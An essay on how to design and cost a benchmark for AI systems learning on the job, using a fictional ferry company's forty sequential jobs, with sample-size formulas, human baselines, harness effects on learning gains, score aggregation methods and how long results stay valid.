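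The tester has to invent new conventions for this test. Rephrasing the questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest as a way to catch models that have trained on a test, wouldn't help much because the conventions would stay the same. Li and colleagues made rules that contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't. That makes prior knowledge nearly useless, but it also makes the game unlike most offices. Drawing each convention at random from plausible alternatives would be closer to real work, since a company's week could reasonably start on several different days.

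The tester can then publish a few example companies and keep the scored ones private. Because all their puzzles and solvers are public, Lenton and colleagues similarly check outside entries on 50 new rules that only they have seen, half for the stream and half for the unseen test. Running a developer's model sends even private jobs to the developer's servers, so the tester needs either a binding promise from the developer not to train on them or a new set of companies each time.

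### How many clients the test needs

One ferry company isn't enough, because a system might happen to suit its conventions. The forty jobs aren't independent measurements either, so the unit that matters is the whole sequence. The usual formula for the number of sequences is:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gain across sequences, and δ is the smallest gain the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of size δ. If σ is 15 points and δ is 5, n is 70.6, so the tester needs 71 sequences. The tester runs each sequence twice, once keeping the past and once without it, so at an assumed $30 per run the test costs about $4,300.

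| Smallest gain to detect | Standard deviation | Sequences | Cost of paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15 points | 18 | $1,080 |
| 5 points | 15 points | 71 | $4,260 |
| 3 points | 15 points | 196 | $11,760 |
| 5 points | 25 points | 196 | $11,760 |

The 15 points are an assumption and could be too low. In *Continual Learning Bench*, the top system's normalised gain ranged from 3 to 71 per cent across six sequences, which covered very different jobs, from poker to radio scans. Gains would vary less across 71 ferry companies, but they would only measure how well a system learns about ferry companies. A battery for generality should spread its sequences over perhaps ten kinds of work. A pilot with a dozen sequences would give a better estimate of σ before anyone pays for the rest.

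Comparing two systems takes more sequences. If their gains vary independently, detecting a 5-point difference requires 142 sequences per system, or about $17,000 in total. Running both systems on the same sequences would probably reduce the number needed, since a company that is hard for one to learn is likely to be hard for the other.

At $30 a run, the jobs also have to be small. That is 75 cents a job, which buys less than four minutes of work at the $12 an hour that Claude Code with Opus 5 cost in *Continual Learning Exam*. If each job took an agent an hour, the paired runs alone would cost about $68,000.

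### What the people would cost

People remember earlier jobs, so the human version of the stateless run needs a new person for each job it tests. For each sequence, one person could do all forty jobs while four newcomers each do one of the later ones. If a job takes half an hour and people earn $50 an hour, the first person costs $1,000. The four newcomers add $200 if each gets an hour, which includes time to get oriented.

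Doing this for all 71 sequences would cost about $85,000. Running only 18 would cost $21,600, but the result would be rough, because scores would reflect differences between people as well as what each person learned. If the human gain varied between sequences with a standard deviation of 25 points, 18 sequences would be enough to reliably detect only a gain of about 17 points or more. That may be enough if people learn most of the conventions.

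Existing human baselines are often less thorough than this. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, had two people attempt each task, with a soft limit of four hours. The stronger of the two beat the AI system on most tasks, but the better of two attempts is a high standard, and two people are too few to show what is typical. They could also use Claude Code, which is realistic. But over a sequence of forty jobs, an assistant that takes notes could do some of the person's learning, so the tester would have to turn off its memory.

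The choice of human participants also matters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's framework for testing general ability, proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. Such a sample suits the ferry jobs, which need careful work with a spreadsheet but no professional training. For jobs in law or chip design, its results would mostly reflect how many adults are lawyers or chip designers.

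One round of checking 71 sequences also takes roughly 300 to 460 hours of specialist time, if two or three specialists each spend 2.14 hours on a sequence, the average that Asawa and colleagues report.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with and without the past | 71 × 2 × $30 | $4,260 |
| Handover and transfer jobs | 71 × 30 × $0.75 | $1,600 |
| People | 18 × $1,200 | $21,600 |
| One round of specialist review | 71 × 2 or 3 people × 2.14 hours × $50 | $15,000–$23,000 |

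So testing the first system costs between $42,000 and $51,000, plus the cost of writing the sequences. Testing the next one costs about $5,900, as long as the jobs stay private.

### Testing the model or the whole product

A model with fixed weights, no saved files and an empty context window at the start of each job has an expected gain of zero. Nobody needs to run the test to find that out. So "the model alone" can only mean the model in some standard harness, and Li and colleagues' results show how much depends on which harness the tester picks. These are the learning gains of two models with different ways of carrying experience from one game to the next:

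| What carried the experience | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, a programming harness with files and tools | +21.3 | +17.1 |
| ReasoningBank's short lessons | +12.3 | +8.3 |
| The model's reflections on each game | +11.6 | +14.8 |
| Full records of earlier games | +11.4 | +16.9 |
| EvoTest, which rewrites the instructions and a helper program | +9.4 | +1.8 |
| Workflows taken from successful games | +0.7 | +4.8 |
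| Nothing | −5.1 | +0.3 |

If a battery required a gain of 10 points, Opus 5 would pass with four of the six memories and Kimi K3 with three. The ranking also changes with the memory, as Opus 5 learns better than Kimi K3 in OpenCode but worse from full records. Small differences mean little, though. Opus 5's gain was −5.1 points when nothing carried over, which suggests that chance or uneven difficulty can move these figures by about 5 points.

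Hendrycks and colleagues would count few of these memories as learning. They test long-term memory storage in a new session with external tools switched off, because they want to measure what a mind can do unaided. They call the use of very long contexts in place of long-term memory a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a weakness. In their view, it takes a lot of compute, overloads the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest using something like a LoRA module that keeps adjusting the weights.

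GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storage under these rules. *a bad definition of agi* (2025), a LessWrong post, objects that this was predictable once the tools were off. That seems right if "external tools" includes a product's own saved notes, though the only example in the rules is internet search. Without those notes, a model with fixed weights has nowhere to keep information between sessions. In that case, the zero reflects the kind of system GPT-5 was and is little evidence of how well it could learn. Still, the suspicion of workarounds has some support. On Lenton and colleagues' puzzles, agents generally needed expert guidance before their notes helped with familiar rules, and the notes helped little or not at all with unseen ones.

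Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose how the parts of a product work together, and results for an isolated model wouldn't show how the product performs. They admit that this makes a model seem more intelligent when someone builds it a better harness, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. For on-the-job learning, the whole product is the better thing to test. An accountant's notebook is part of how she works, and using it shouldn't count against her. But the result should be reported under the full name, "Opus 5 in OpenCode", and a second run in one common harness would help people compare models.

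### Where existing frameworks put learning

Storage accounts for 10 per cent of the total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, and most of that is for recall. Linking faces, voices and names is worth 2 per cent, remembering stories, films and past events 3 per cent, and reproducing things exactly another 3 per cent. The two items closest to learning a job are worth 1 per cent each: applying a user's preferences and corrections a week later without a reminder, and carrying out a procedure the user has taught.

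Google DeepMind's framework, from March 2026, covers learning more fully. Its ten faculties include learning, which means acquiring new knowledge or skill, and memory, which means keeping it. Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning, including learning from consequences, from watching others and from practice. They note that many current systems learn only in training or within the context window, and that a robust system should also retain what it learns over time. But the framework is still a plan for a battery, and they list learning among the areas where existing tests have large gaps. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

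The ferry test would fit this plan a little awkwardly, because Burnell and colleagues want each task to isolate one faculty so that a low score points to a particular weakness. A ferry report needs reading, arithmetic and planning as well as learning. Subtracting the stateless score removes much of the effect of those other faculties. Burnell and colleagues also want tests of complete workflows, and the forty jobs could serve as one.

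Levels of AGI, an older Google DeepMind framework, has no separate score for learning. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the framework gives learning new skills as an example of the metacognitive tasks that a general system performs.

### Average, minimum or separate result

In Hendrycks and colleagues' total, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90 per cent on processing speed and nothing on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. If one system scores 90 in nine areas and zero in learning, and another scores 75 in all ten, their averages are 81 and 75, so the system that learns nothing ranks higher.

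With a strict minimum, where the weakest area is the whole score, the same two systems get 0 and 75. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something in between, using a family of averages:

AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The s values are the scores in n areas. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores, and as p goes towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati applied the formula to an ability profile for GPT-5 that averaged 58 per cent. The result fell to 50 per cent at p = 0.5, 16 per cent at p = 0, and about zero at p = −0.5. Averaged over all values of p from −1 to 1, it was 24 per cent.

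The 16 is less precise than it looks, because it depends largely on an arbitrary constant. GPT-5 scored zero for storage, which makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny positive number. With a floor of 1 per cent instead, the same scores give about 39. The method works better when every area has a real score above zero. Fourati also tried raising the storage score to 30 per cent, which adds three points to the ordinary average but takes the geometric mean above 50.

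Fourati rejects the strict minimum because it doesn't change until the weakest area improves, which hides progress elsewhere. The minimum is also sensitive to noise. With 71 sequences, the measured gain has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. If the pass mark is a measured gain of 5, a system whose true gain is exactly 5 will fail half the time. It is better to require the measured gain to exceed its margin of error. That system then passes four times in five, and one that learns nothing passes about once in forty. A pass mark tied to human learning would be even less reliable, because the human figure, from 18 sequences, would have a margin of nearly 12 points.

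Reporting the learning result separately, beside the main score, avoids most of this, and both Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues recommend publishing a profile. For the ferry test, the line might read: gain 12 points, margin 3.5; people gained 20; no advantage over a written handover; no measurable transfer. This would be more useful to an employer than any single number. But headlines give totals and leave out profiles. So a minimum learning score still makes sense for one claim, that a system can take over a long-term job, because anyone who relies on that claim is relying on the system's ability to learn.

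### Whether a general system has to learn on the job

Some people would leave learning out of the battery. If a system does excellent work on its first day, it may not matter that its work is no better on the fortieth. A system that scores 97 out of 100 at the start can gain only three more points. Human workers may need months to learn a job partly because they start out knowing so little.

Learning over months could also be inessential to general intelligence. Johnson reports in a University of California article that Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks think many qualities people associate with human thought come from our biology and aren't needed for general intelligence. They think leading language models already meet the standards they would apply to people, up to expert level. Even the comparison with amnesia partly supports the idea that such learning is inessential, since a person with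 amnesia can still reason well.

Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much of their case rests on benchmark results, and that benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions. This doesn't show that learning is essential, but it means that high scores on separate tasks can't settle the question. An early description of artificial general intelligence, which Burnell and colleagues quote from the book that took the term as its title, also supports requiring learning. It includes learning to solve problems that a system "didn't know about at the time of [its] creation".

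The more practical reply is that even a very capable system can't know on day one a fact that doesn't exist yet. The ferry company changes its definition of lateness at job 25. A very capable system that starts at job 30 will use the wrong threshold unless somebody tells it about the change, and telling it every time takes work. The handover comparison measures how much this matters. If a fresh copy with a good handover matches the experienced one, the objection largely succeeds, provided that people at the client are willing to do the learning themselves and keep the handover up to date for the system to use.

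The ferry test is necessary for claiming that a system can replace an employee, but not for claiming that it can solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems.

### How long a result stays valid

An ability score goes out of date as soon as the system learns something, which for a good learner means after every job. The measured gain stays valid longer because it describes U in the update rule, the procedure that turns experience into new weights or notes, and U may stay the same while the weights and stored state change. A new model, a new harness or a different memory setting can change U, and the old result is then only a guess at the new gain.

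Reynolds complains that systems are "tested once and scored". If the first test used 71 sequences, a retest needs only another 24 to detect a 10-point fall in the gain, at a cost of about $1,400. That is affordable for each major release, but not for every version of something like Cursor's Composer, which can change up to 33 times a week and would cost about $48,000 a week to retest. A monthly check, with an extra one whenever the memory system changes, would be more sensible.

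The result also holds only for the number of jobs tested. A test of forty jobs can't show whether notes start to contradict each other by job 400. Asawa and colleagues kept their sequences to tens of tasks because longer ones cost more and are harder to validate, so this limit will probably remain for a while. A tester could run a few systems for several hundred jobs and look for a decline. Detecting a decline takes far fewer sequences than estimating the gain precisely.

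Human baselines also go out of date. If people may use an AI assistant, their scores will rise as the assistant improves, so within months a comparison may overstate how well the tested system does relative to people.

Someone also has to decide when an old verdict expires, and the frameworks handle this poorly. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of Levels of AGI still rated current systems "emerging", not yet "competent". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the framework has no fixed procedure for changing its levels or choice of benchmarks, so its makers revise them at their discretion. A learning test could avoid this problem by publishing its expiry conditions with the result: the model and harness versions, the memory settings, the number of jobs, and the date by which it must be rerun.
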